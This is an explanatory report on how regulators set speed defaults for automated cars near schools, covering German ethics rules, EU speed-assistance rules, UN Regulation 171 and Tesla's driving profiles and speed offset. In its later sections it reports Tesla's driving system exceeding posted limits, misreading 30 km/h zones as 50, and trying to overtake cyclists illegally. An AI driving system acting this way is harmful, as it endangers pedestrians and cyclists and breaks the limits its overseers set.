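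A floor of protection restrains the hurried owner just as much, but leaves occupants free to choose any setting that is as safe as the floor or safer. However, it protects people only on the measures it covers. A car set to a hurried profile could obey the 40 km/h limit but drive closer to the parked cars or brake later. The floor should therefore cover several measures, or limit the risk to each person directly, as the Munich planner does with its maximum acceptable risk. Inspectors can save effort by testing only the most assertive setting, provided it's the most dangerous on every measure.

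The bounded range also limits how cautiously the car can drive. This protects people from the side effects of a car crawling past the school at 15 km/h, such as an impatient driver overtaking it where children cross. The occupant can still choose any setting between the two limits. A manufacturer could weaken the range by labelling its upper end "normal", so inspectors should check the labels as well as the speeds at both ends.

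A changeable default that returns each time the car starts protects the child from owners who never open the menu, and from those who chose a fast setting on an expressway last week and forgot. The occupant can still legally choose any setting for the length of the trip, perhaps with one press of a button. An inspector can easily confirm that the car starts in the right setting, but that doesn't show how many people leave it there.

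That number determines whether the returning default works better than the floor. Suppose half of all owners are hurried, and the harm to the child rises with the square of the impact speed. Under the floor, half of the cars hit her at 28 km/h. Under the returning default, only the cars whose owners have changed it hit her, but at 44 km/h. The two designs cause equal harm if owners change the default in about one car in five. The risk of death probably rises faster than the square of the speed, in which case the returning default would match the floor only if even fewer owners changed it.

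A default that varies by place can be stricter where it matters. A rule for every street has to be tolerable on streets without children, which is why the floor in this example allows 40 km/h. A rule for school streets at school times can limit cars to 30 km/h, which would delay the hurried owner by about 10 seconds. She keeps her choice elsewhere and at night. She could evade the rule by taking a parallel street, which may only move the danger to other children, or by never updating her maps. An authority would check compliance by comparing the car's position and speed with an official map, which somebody would have to keep accurate.

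A city could also combine these designs, with a firm limit near schools, a looser floor everywhere else, and, above that floor, a gentle default that occupants may change. This seems better than any of the five alone, because it reserves the firmest rules for the places where a child is most likely to step into the road.

### Germany's rules for every car

Germany was the first country to legislate for crashes in which a self-driving car can't avoid harming someone. The law built on the work of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of 14 chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives. Some of the 20 rules in its report cover everyday driving: regulators should approve automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and the cars should drive defensively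 and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Its last sentence, the most important for third parties, forbids people involved in creating the risks of travel from sacrificing those who are not involved.

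If a car could avoid a lorry only by driving onto a pavement where children are waiting outside a school, this sentence would rule out doing so. So would Lawlor's rule, under which the car brakes and stays in its lane. It is less clear whether the sentence protects a child who runs into the road, because the commission doesn't define who counts as involved. A cyclist's status is also unclear, since she takes part in traffic but creates far less danger than a car does.

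The commission rejected any duty to sacrifice one's own life for others, so an occupant's protection doesn't automatically rank below that of an innocent person outside the car. However, occupants may not save themselves at the expense of someone uninvolved.

The members could not fully agree on whether a car may kill one person to save several. They accepted that engineers might program cars to minimise the number of victims if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person for others, except perhaps when all of them are already in imminent danger.

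Ending selfish settings wouldn't meet the condition of equal benefit if it put people who never walk at even slightly more risk, as in the invented figures for pedestrians. A defender of pedestrians would then have to appeal to fairness, or to the commission's separate rule on vulnerable road users.

Parliament adopted only part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid harming one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act neither forbids offsetting victims against one another nor requires a car to save the larger number.

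The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), followed in June 2022, and lawmakers amended it in May 2026. The 2022 version also covered the situation von Hugo described when he said Mercedes would save the people inside its cars. Under that version, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside must not give those people's protection a lower priority than its occupants'. EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, also from 2022, include a similar requirement and add that the car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable people are.

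The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair argues that this leaves the hardest decision to private companies. If a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one, German law has no definite answer, so the manufacturer chooses. He thinks the European Convention on Human Rights neither forbids nor requires a rule that favours the larger group, although a state's duty to protect life might support one. In his view, such a rule would usually compare probabilities of harm rather than select a person for certain death. He also argues that a law for software needs numbers, because general principles can guide a human driver but leave a programmer with many options.

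The lack of numbers matters even more at the school. In the simplified cost function, the decree requires the weight on third parties' risk, *d*, to be at least as high as the weight on the occupants' risk, *c*, but it doesn't restrict *a*, the weight on delay. Passing the school at 50 km/h instead of 30 km/h puts the occupants in little danger, so the conflict is between 10 seconds of their time and the child's risk, which the requirement on *c* and *d* doesn't settle. The general duty to avoid and reduce harm might cover it, but a manufacturer could reply that 50 km/h is the legal limit.

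The law also has a narrow scope. According to the Bundestag, it was initially meant for autonomous vehicles in defined operating areas. It therefore doesn't cover a supervised car whose driver has picked a hurried profile, which is the more common case today.

### The speed default that returns

Ordinary cars in the EU already have a default that turns back on each time the car starts. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares the car's speed with the limit and warns the driver or limits the car's speed. It has been compulsory on new cars in the EU since July 2024, according to *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements.

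The system obtains the speed limit from road signs, maps or both, and must display it. A numerical sign on the road takes precedence over a map. Manufacturers choose how the car responds when the driver exceeds the limit: with a sound, a vibration, other feedback the driver can feel, or automatic speed control. The driver may switch ISA off, fully or in part, but it comes back on each time the car starts. Switching it back on must not take more steps than switching it off, and a light stays on while the whole system is inactive.

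The regulation also requires that testers at periodic vehicle inspections be able to see whether the system has a fault and, where the car's technology allows, verify its software electronically. They must also be able to identify the version of any map the system uses. Manufacturers must protect the system against simple unauthorised changes or provide a second way to check that it works.

ISA depends on the speed limit the city has set. On the street in this example, it would not intervene if the hurried owner's car went 50 km/h. If the city put up a 30 km/h sign for the school, the same default would start protecting children there without any manufacturer having to write a new rule.

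Under an exception in the regulation, ISA may switch itself off, without telling the driver, while an automated system that detects and responds to events controls the speed. Protecting the child then depends on the rules for that system. Tesla's supervised system in Europe, for example, offers drivers a speed offset (Claims Journal, 2026).

Other bodies can strengthen the default without legislation. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, awards points for a speed-limit display only if it is on at the start of each journey. This affects only manufacturers who want the points, but most manufacturers advertise their ratings.

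### How many drivers switch it off?

Surveys differ widely on how many drivers switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA). In a January 2025 survey of 1,561 UK car owners, reported in Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, 46% of users said they switched it off some of the time. Most of those who had disabled it felt they didn't need it. In *Choosing a new vehicle*, by the road safety charity Brake, 10.9% said they had switched it off, though the respondents may include people whose cars don't have it.

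Professional drivers may behave differently. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 500 truck drivers, in which 16% said they turned off ISA and 56% said they turned off lane-keeping assistance. The Council campaigns for stronger vehicle safety rules.

Comparing the returning default with a floor requires the share of journeys driven without ISA, which none of these percentages measures. A driver who switches it off once a month counts the same as one who does so every morning. The returning default would be clearly worse than the floor in the invented example if the 46% switched ISA off on every trip past a school, but clearly better if they did so on one trip in ten. Better data should exist, because the regulation obliged manufacturers to report, every six months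 for two years from July 2024, how long or how far drivers drove with the system on and off, and how often they overrode it.

Drivers seem to leave systems on when they work well. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) surveyed more than 13,000 people, mostly in Germany and Austria. Only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, while 30.7% switched off lane-keeping assistance. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.76 for adaptive cruise control and 2.80 for lane-keeping assistance. But drivers also turn on cruise control because they want it, so the difference doesn't show that accuracy alone keeps people from switching a system off.

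Accuracy is a problem for ISA, especially at schools. Awan reports road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for insurers. The best car showed the correct limit for 98.39% of the distance it drove, and the worst for 91.3%. At places where the limit changed, the best car was right 90.3% of the time and the worst 74.3%. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5 mph and 100 mph.

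EU approval uses the distance measure, so a car can score well despite errors that endanger schoolchildren. On a 10-kilometre trip, the 200 metres beside the school are 2% of the distance. A car that missed the school's lower speed limit every day but got everything else right would score 98%, about the same as the best car in the test.

### What the default does to speed

The clearest evidence on speed comes from New York City, which fitted intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to 500 of its own vehicles and drove them 2.9 million miles. The time these vehicles spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64% relative to a control group, according to ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024). Landsman's *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024) explains that the first part of the analysis paired each of 270 vehicles with a matched control vehicle.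 In 160 of the pairs, both vehicles had the same make, model, year and city agency, so the difference is unlikely to simply reflect newer vehicles or departments with calmer drivers.

New York's version is stricter than the European minimum, because it actively limits the vehicle's speed. Its override lasts only 15 seconds, whereas a European driver who switches ISA off can leave it off until the car next starts. Cities Today reported that drivers in New York used the override about 600 times over almost 215,000 kilometres early in the trial, or about once every 360 kilometres. They stayed within the limit 99% of the time.

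The short override could still last long enough for a car to pass an entire school. At 50 km/h, a car covers 208 metres in 15 seconds, slightly more than the length of the school in this example. A city could solve this by disabling the override near schools, which would combine the returning default with a firm one that varies by place.

The 64% reduction probably overstates how much private owners would reduce their speeding near schools. City employees drive their employer's vehicles, and the employer can see how they use them. The reduction was especially large on fast roads such as highways, where there are no schools. The measure also wouldn't count a vehicle passing a school at 30 mph in a 20 mph zone as speeding, because it is only 10 mph over the limit.

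Estimates of the effect on crashes are more modest. MdynamiX cites an Austrian study in which ISA could reduce crashes by 8% in 2040, compared with 24% for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. These forecasts depend on how many drivers leave the systems on, and they don't show how much pedestrians would benefit.

### Can a default bind software trained end to end?

In conventional driving software, separate parts detect the surroundings, plan a trajectory and operate the controls. An engineer can impose a 30 km/h limit near schools by adding it to the planner. An end-to-end system is one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data into driving commands. Any tendency it has to slow near schools is spread across a huge number of learned values, not written in a line of code. Engineers can make slowing more likely by training the model on more examples of slow driving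 near schools, but they can't guarantee it this way.

European regulators already face this problem. At a meeting in June, Gouweleeuw and Mostert of the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave two reasons why such systems may not satisfy UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance (*ADAS L2 developments*, 2026). Engineers sometimes can't, in practice, hold the model to specific limits, and traditional tests assume that behaviour is repeatable, which may not be true of the model.

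A manufacturer can still obtain type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle or system, through an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's approval law. It must explain why the technology is incompatible with the existing rules, describe the technology's effects on safety, and present test results showing that the car is at least as safe as the rules require. At first, the approval covers only one member state. Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe a process that includes auditing the manufacturer's safety management, examining the system's safety concept, checking any simulator used to produce evidence, and testing the car on a track and on public roads. Monitoring continues after approval, and the manufacturer must assess how software updates affect the exemption.

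This process is a test of whether the car as a whole is safe enough. A regulator needs something more specific to impose a particular default, and has three main options.

One kind of default is a rule checker, a conventional program separate from the learned model. The model proposes a trajectory, and the checker compares it with written rules before the car follows it. If the trajectory would reach 46 km/h beside a school, the checker rejects it and substitutes one that slows to 30 km/h. Inspectors can read the checker's code even if they can't interpret the model. Mo and colleagues' safety supervisor is a related idea.

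But a checker can enforce only what it can detect. If it relies on the same cameras and misses the school sign, it will approve the fast trajectory. A speed limit is an easy rule to write, but to enforce a rule such as "let a waiting child cross", the checker would have to recognise the child and judge whether she wants to cross, the kind of problem that led engineers to use machine learning. The checker also needs a driving model that produces a trajectory in advance, since a single steering or braking command reveals little about where the car will be in three seconds.

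Another option is to constrain the model's output directly. The model can output any speed, but the part of the car that carries out its commands won't exceed 30 km/h in the school zone. This is simpler than a checker, which has to evaluate a whole plan. It can also implement any of the five designs, since the limit applies to both the occupant's choice and the model's output.

A constraint has to take effect smoothly. A car braking gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, takes about 41 metres to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, so it should start slowing before it reaches a school. A speed cap that took effect halfway through overtaking could leave the car in the opposite lane. Limits on steering are riskier still, because they might stop the car from avoiding a child. Constraints therefore work better for speed and acceleration than for how much room a car gives a cyclist.

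The remaining option is to test how the car behaves without examining how it makes decisions, as a driving examiner does with a person. The Dutch process includes what Gouweleeuw and Mostert call a driving behaviour exam, and they stress the need to prove that the results are statistically relevant. For example, to be 95% confident that a car exceeds 30 km/h on fewer than one in 1,000 passes of the school, a tester would need about 3,000 passes in a row without a violation. A simulator can supply many of these passes if it is realistic enough.

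Occupants' settings add to the testing, because a car with five driving profiles needs testing in each of them, or at least in the most assertive. If the car keeps learning from its owner after approval, the version on the street is no longer the one that passed. The German commission's rule 18 would allow self-learning systems only if they meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle and do not undermine the other rules. It also recommends that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, from which regulators could develop standard tests. A school with hidden kerbs would be a good scenario to include, and testers could run it on a car that had learned from an impatient owner.

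Data from cars in use can reveal failures that tests miss, but they can also be misleading. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence for its supervised system, compares collision rates by type of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on mostly when driving is easy. A good average on local streets could also hide poor driving near schools when children are arriving in the morning.

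A constraint on the output seems the best of these remedies for speed near a school, with tests to confirm that it works. Following distance and passing clearance would probably need a checker as well. Behavioural tests may be the only practical way to enforce a default for courtesy, such as waiting for a child who hesitates at the kerb.

### Objections to outside defaults

A uniform rule can repeat a mistake in every car. If 30 km/h were too fast for a particular school, every car would pass it too fast, and nobody could learn from owners who had chosen differently. Rules can also stay in force too long. ETSC (2026) opposes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 to freeze safety standards for small electric cars for ten years. The car industry had requested the freeze because of development costs. A similar freeze on rules for automated driving would keep defaults that were set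 when people had little experience with them.

This is a stronger objection to a fixed setting than to a floor, which lets manufacturers and careful owners do better and so lets regulators see whether stricter driving works. A rule can also specify a result, such as being able to stop for a child who steps out 10 metres ahead, and leave the method open. It also helps to set review dates, as the ISA regulation did when it required an assessment of the different kinds of feedback by the end of 2025. The exemption procedure for new technology can also lead to rule changes. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the Commission must start adapting the rules concerned once the EU authorises an exemption.

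The opposite complaint about changeable defaults is that they achieve too little, and the Which? survey gives some support to this. However, Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* reports that front crash prevention was on in 94% of the vehicles in a US study. Drivers often can't disable those systems, though, so the figure reflects firm rules more than the power of defaults. The New York results are better evidence that a default can hold when drivers can override it, but only briefly. Where a mistake could kill a child, a regulator has good reason not to rely on a changeable default alone.

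The German commission raised an objection of principle. It wrote that autonomous people may make unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit, and that no ethical rule always places safety before freedom. It welcomed systems that warn drivers but was wary of systems that issue commands, which it thought might need a decision by the legislature. Its main worry was paternalism, but a speed rule at a school protects other people, and the commission's rule 4 requires a balance between personal freedom and the freedom and safety of others. A legislature could therefore impose a firm limit at schools, and only warn drivers where they mostly endanger themselves, without abandoning the commission's principles.

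Buyers might also avoid cars with defaults set from outside, as many survey respondents said they would avoid cars that could sacrifice them. Speed defaults are a much smaller imposition, and Claims Journal's *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (2024) reports that most of 1,802 American drivers supported anti-speeding technology. It also cites a finding that about half of drivers had gone at least 15 mph over the limit in the past month, so some supporters may still not buy a car that limits their speed.

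If a rule covers all new cars, buyers can't escape it by switching brands, but they can still keep an old car. Which? describes Eileen, a 75-year-old whose new Hyundai once gave the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80 mph and pulled at the steering when she passed parked cars. She seriously considered getting "some old, beat-up car from five years ago" instead. She complained that the technology didn't work, so she might well accept a default that slowed her car only at real school signs.

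## How have regulators handled driving styles chosen by drivers?

The main real test case is Tesla's driving system, which a driver has to supervise, so regulators' decisions about it wouldn't necessarily apply to a private car that needs no supervision. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* explains that in Europe an authority tests this kind of software before customers get it, while nobody in the United States approves it in advance. American regulators step in later, if they suspect a defect.

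### From rolling stops to Mad Max

In early 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) dealt with a driving style that Tesla drivers could select. Tesla's software could then let a car roll slowly through a junction with stop signs on every side if it detected nobody nearby, as many human drivers do. Tesla listed this among the features of a profile called Assertive. After talks with NHTSA, Tesla issued a recall that removed the behaviour through a software update. Drivers had selected the profile and were legally responsible for stopping, but NHTSA didn't accept that as a reason to leave rolling stops in the software.

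Tesla went on to offer drivers more choices of speed. In its release notes from November 2025, it describes Sloth as slower than Chill and more conservative in its choice of lane, and Mad Max as faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes. The fifth profile, Standard, is in the middle. The update also changed the function of the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which used to set the exact margin by which the car could exceed the speed limit and now switches between profiles.

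Tesla's Mad Max mode quickly drew regulators' attention. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information after some drivers reported on social media that the mode exceeded posted speed limits. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quoted the agency as saying, "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle." Tesla didn't comment, but it reposted a message recommending the mode to anyone who was running late.

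Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a much larger investigation into whether the system breaks traffic law. It covered 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car using the system entered a junction against a red light and then collided with another vehicle. The reports don't prove a defect, and Shepardson doesn't connect them to any particular profile.

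NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. In 2026 it escalated a separate Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it believes a safety problem may be real and significant. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that this investigation concerns sun glare, fog and dust, not traffic violations.

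The agency holds drivers responsible for each trip, but it also investigates the manufacturer and can force a recall if the software is the problem. It is still unclear whether the agency will treat a fast driving profile as a defect, as it treated rolling stops.

### Owners who wanted a lower number

Some owners complained that the new profiles drove too fast for them. In October 2025, the owner of a Model Y told NHTSA that the previous version had let drivers cap the car's speed at a set margin over the limit, such as 10% or 15%. The owner said the new Standard profile often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively. The complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), is one person's unverified account.

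The case of Fred Lambert, editor of the electric-car site Electrek, is better documented. He was demonstrating Tesla's Full Self-Driving to two passengers in Quebec when a police officer ticketed him for going 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket*, he says that he was using the Standard driving style and had switched the system on less than two minutes earlier. He found Sloth and Chill too slow and Hurry too fast. With the old control, he would have set a margin of 15 km/h over the limit, and the car would have stayed at about 65 km/h.

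A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 78 km/h, Lambert's car had 2.4 times as much as it would have had at the speed limit, and at 65 km/h it would have had 1.7 times as much. Restoring his control would have helped anyone crossing that road, although he would still have been speeding.

Taking a choice away from occupants therefore doesn't automatically protect people outside the car. Tesla replaced the owner's speed setting with its own judgement, and the car drove faster on this road as a result. Capping the car's speed at the legal limit would avoid this. That wouldn't satisfy Lambert, who thinks an automated car should be able to exceed the limit, within reason, when the rest of the traffic does.

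### What UN Regulation 171 allows

European regulators had a rule on driver-chosen settings before Tesla's system arrived. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers Level 2 driver assistance and entered into force in September 2024. Under it, a system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the speed limit it has recognised.

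However, the regulation also requires the car to let the driver set a maximum speed, which can be higher than the road's limit. The car must then give at least a visual signal when it is speeding, and it may never assist the driver at speeds above the country's highest limit.

Because the regulation bans default offsets, a driver who wants to speed has to choose to do so again when a lower limit begins. Suppose a driver sets a maximum of 45 km/h where the limit is 30, then turns into a street where the limit is 20. Under the regulation, the car's maximum drops to 20 km/h, although a manufacturer may let the driver reject the change. With a default offset of 50% above the limit, the car would aim for 30 km/h in the new street without the driver deciding anything.

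Regulators are less strict about following distance. For passenger cars, the manufacturer can satisfy the rule by showing the driver the current setting or by telling her at the start that it is below two seconds. She can then keep the short gap without the agreement of the people in the car ahead.

The rule on speed followed a dispute about who should decide how fast a car goes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Assessment of speed variance* (2023) records that OICA, the international carmakers' association, argued at a UN working party in September 2023 that the driver should. OICA pointed out that cars misread speed limits, that road signs can be poor or ambiguous, and that sometimes only a person can judge what the traffic requires.

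The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that roads where vehicles' speeds vary widely have more crashes, and concluded that managing every vehicle's speed works better than restricting only some vehicles. If only the cars with driver assistance kept to the limit, speeds could vary even more.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted the systems to enforce the limits they detected, and saw no justification for letting a driver set a higher speed. It was willing to accept an override through the accelerator pedal, which would have let drivers speed only while they kept a foot on the pedal. Norway also wanted the stricter approach. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the research centre and prevailed, while Sweden reserved judgement until it could assess the whole system.

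### Sweden, Germany and the 10% cap

The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave Tesla's system its first European approval in April 2026. European drivers don't get the profiles from Sloth to Mad Max. According to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE, they got two other speed functions instead: a "contextual max speed" that adjusts to the flow of traffic, and a speed offset that the driver could set as high as 50%.

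The Finnish regulator Traficom describes the contextual setting as a deviation from current legislation. ETSC (2026) said in September that the offset breached UN and EU rules, and called on member states to reject both functions.

The Dutch approval relies on the EU's exemption for new technology, so a conflict with Regulation 171 isn't decisive by itself. But the menu for exceeding the speed limit is separate from what makes Tesla's learned driving model hard to test. Tesla can shrink or remove the menu with an update, as it later showed, and it is hard to see why novelty elsewhere in the system should excuse it.

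In a letter dated 30 April 2026 to the committee of member states that decides on EU-wide approval, Sweden's Transport Administration recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the function. It argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits could undermine both the law and the safety benefits expected from automation. The Administration has an advisory role, while the Swedish Transport Agency represents the country on the committee. In June, the Agency was still working out its position.

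Other countries were satisfied that a human remained responsible. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was still a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver has ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority gave a similar answer. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's position is that the driver is in control and can take over at any time.

Germany proposed a compromise, and on 6 October 2026 its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla had agreed to limit the offset to 10%. He promised to support rapid approval across Europe. Germany had also called the name Full Self-Driving somewhat misleading. The Dutch approval incorporated changes on both points on 3 November, according to the French trade site Tesla Mag (2026). Tesla now calls the European system Tesla Assisted Driving, and the offset cannot exceed 10% and resets to 0% each time the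 car starts.

The reset returns the offset to its default, as happens with the EU's speed warnings. The RDW also required other speed-related functions to be off by default, but did not specify which. It called the changes minor and kept the approval valid on the same terms. The update has since reached cars in Europe. Lautier notes in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that Sweden still wants no speeding margin.

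The EU-wide decision was still pending at the start of December 2026. The committee had discussed the system in June and October without voting. It then moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December, as ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports. The draft agenda mentions a possible vote, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also treats the vote as only a possibility.

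Authorisation needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. About a dozen countries had accepted the Dutch approval by late November. A rejection would invalidate those national approvals. An authorisation would start the process of amending Regulation 171, as ETSC points out, and the ban on default offsets could change.

### From 45 to 33 km/h

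In a 30 km/h zone, the old offset allowed the car to travel at up to 45 km/h, and the new one allows up to 33. At 45 km/h, the car has (45/30)² = 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at the limit, and at 33 km/h it has (33/30)² = 1.21 times. The change therefore removes about five sixths of the extra energy the old offset allowed.

Energy is only a rough guide to whether a pedestrian survives. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander published a widely used estimate in 2009, in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*. They fitted a curve to German crash records for people aged 15 or over whom the front of a car had hit:

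risk of death = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09*v*))

Here *v* is the speed at impact in km/h. For a car that doesn't brake before the collision, the curve gives these figures:

| Impact speed | Energy compared with 30 km/h | Pedestrian's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.00 | 1.5% |
| 33 km/h | 1.21 | 1.9% |
| 45 km/h | 2.25 | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h | 2.78 | 8.3% |
| 55 km/h | 3.36 | 12.5% |

By this estimate, a collision at the old ceiling was 3.7 times as likely to kill as one at the limit, and a collision at the new ceiling is 1.3 times as likely. Other estimates are steeper. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, cites a World Health Organization figure that death is nearly six times as likely at 44 km/h as at 30. The German curve gives 3.4 times for the same speeds. It also leaves out children,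 who are a large part of the reason for 30 km/h zones.

Both estimates take the impact speed as given, but a faster car also has less time to brake. In the school example, a car doing 30 km/h could just stop for a child who stepped out 10 metres ahead. With the same reaction time and braking, a car doing 33 km/h hits the child at about 10 km/h, and one doing 45 km/h hits the child at about 37. The cap, which holds the car to 33 km/h instead of 45, removes more than 90% of the impact energy in this case, but the car still hits a child it would have stopped for at 30.

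Driving at 33 km/h instead of 30 saves the occupants about two seconds on a 200-metre street. If France allows the system, the cap would lower its maximum speed on French motorways from 195 to 143 km/h, by Tesla Mag's calculation. That reduction would greatly benefit people in other cars but do little for pedestrians.

### Speeding with the offset switched off

The cap is a percentage of the speed limit that the car has recognised. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, a 10% offset lets it travel at 55 km/h, and even a zero offset lets it travel at 50 km/h.

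Johanna.be found that this kind of error was common in Brussels. The group tested Tesla's system over three days in July 2026, covering about 400 km. The car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches and averaged 44 km/h on those. Where no traffic or red lights slowed it, the figures were 59% and about 46 km/h. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42% of cases.

Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the testers had switched off the offset and used the standard mode, so the offset caused none of this. The car often read the 30 km/h sign correctly, but a few seconds later it displayed a limit of 50 km/h and sped up without having passed another sign. The driver saw a wrong limit on about 90% of the stretches. A Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition displayed the correct limit every time on the same routes, so the signs didn't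 cause the errors.

Johanna.be found the car otherwise cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to. A car can evidently yield well to people it has detected while driving too fast for someone it hasn't detected yet. However, the car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the driver had to intervene.

Johanna.be has a clear interest in the outcome, and three days of driving in one city is a small test of software that Tesla keeps changing. The test also predates the November update, which may have fixed some of the errors. Still, the comparison with the Citroën is hard to dismiss. If the errors persist, they endanger pedestrians in Brussels more than the offset does, because 44 km/h is much worse than 33 and can happen without the driver choosing it.

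The regulatory dispute has centred on the offset, probably because a number in a menu is easy to see and negotiate. The car's actual speed matters more to a person crossing the street, so a regulator would do better to test that speed directly, with each available setting, on streets with low speed limits.

### The case for letting the car exceed the limit

The first reason for letting the car exceed the limit is traffic flow. The RDW's statement presents the offset as a margin for cases where safety and smooth traffic require it. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must also aim to avoid disrupting traffic, in a "safety-oriented" way. Tesla has relied on the same idea for years. Klender's *Tesla adds new feature with FSD Beta v12* quotes the company's description of a function from January 2024 that chose the "most natural" speed, taking account of the road, traffic, conditions, limit and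 driver's profile.

The argument is strongest on a fast road, where a car travelling much slower than the rest forces other drivers to brake or change lanes. It is much weaker in a 30 km/h zone. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to 30 makes the cars behind it do the same, which may annoy their drivers but helps anyone crossing. An impatient driver might overtake dangerously, so the benefit isn't certain.

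Driving at a "natural" speed also often means breaking the speed limit. A seminar document published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023) reports that speeding rates on urban roads range from 35% to 75% across European countries. Tesla said in a study released in September 2026 that cars using its system don't speed excessively and match the traffic around them (The Straits Times, *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds*, 2026). Even if that is right, the system is learning or copying the speeding that limits are meant to correct. The Joint Research Centre's finding on differing speeds suggests slowing everyone down, which is harder if automated cars follow the drivers who speed.

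Another defence of the offset is that without it, some drivers would switch the system off and speed anyway, possibly driving less carefully around pedestrians than the car would. Lambert already uses the system less on ordinary roads because he can't set the speed he wants. If a 10% margin kept such drivers using an otherwise safer system, it could reduce the total danger. That depends on the system driving more safely than its owners on the streets where they use it, which regulators have found difficult to establish.

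The available record doesn't show whether the system is safer than human drivers. The RDW said in June 2026 that almost 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". In the safest European countries, roughly five people die on the roads for every billion kilometres that vehicles travel. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.12 deaths over 24 million km, so a system somewhat better or somewhat worse than they are would probably cause none. Counts of minor collisions and near misses would be more informative, particularly if the RDW published them separately for low-speed streets.

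The last defence is that 10% is a small margin. Drivers often drift a few km/h over the limit, and Regulation 171 allows reasonable technical tolerances, for instance because speedometers aren't exact. One car at 33 km/h adds very little danger on any one street.

Even small changes in speed can matter, however. The Global Road Safety Facility's document cites an ETSC estimate that lowering the average speed on all EU roads by 1 km/h would save around 2,000 lives a year. The effect of Tesla's offset would be far smaller because its cars are a small share of the traffic, but the approval could set a precedent for other manufacturers. A tolerance for imprecise instruments also has a different purpose from a setting that lets the driver aim above the limit. Adding a 10% allowance to a measuring error produces more speeding than either would alone.

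A 10% cap with a reset seems an acceptable compromise on a motorway because it keeps drivers using the system. In a 30 km/h zone, the same cap saves the occupants so little time that it is hard to defend. Regulators could set the offset to zero wherever the limit is 30 km/h or lower and allow it elsewhere. This would depend on the car recognising those zones.

### Does making the driver liable protect the person hit?

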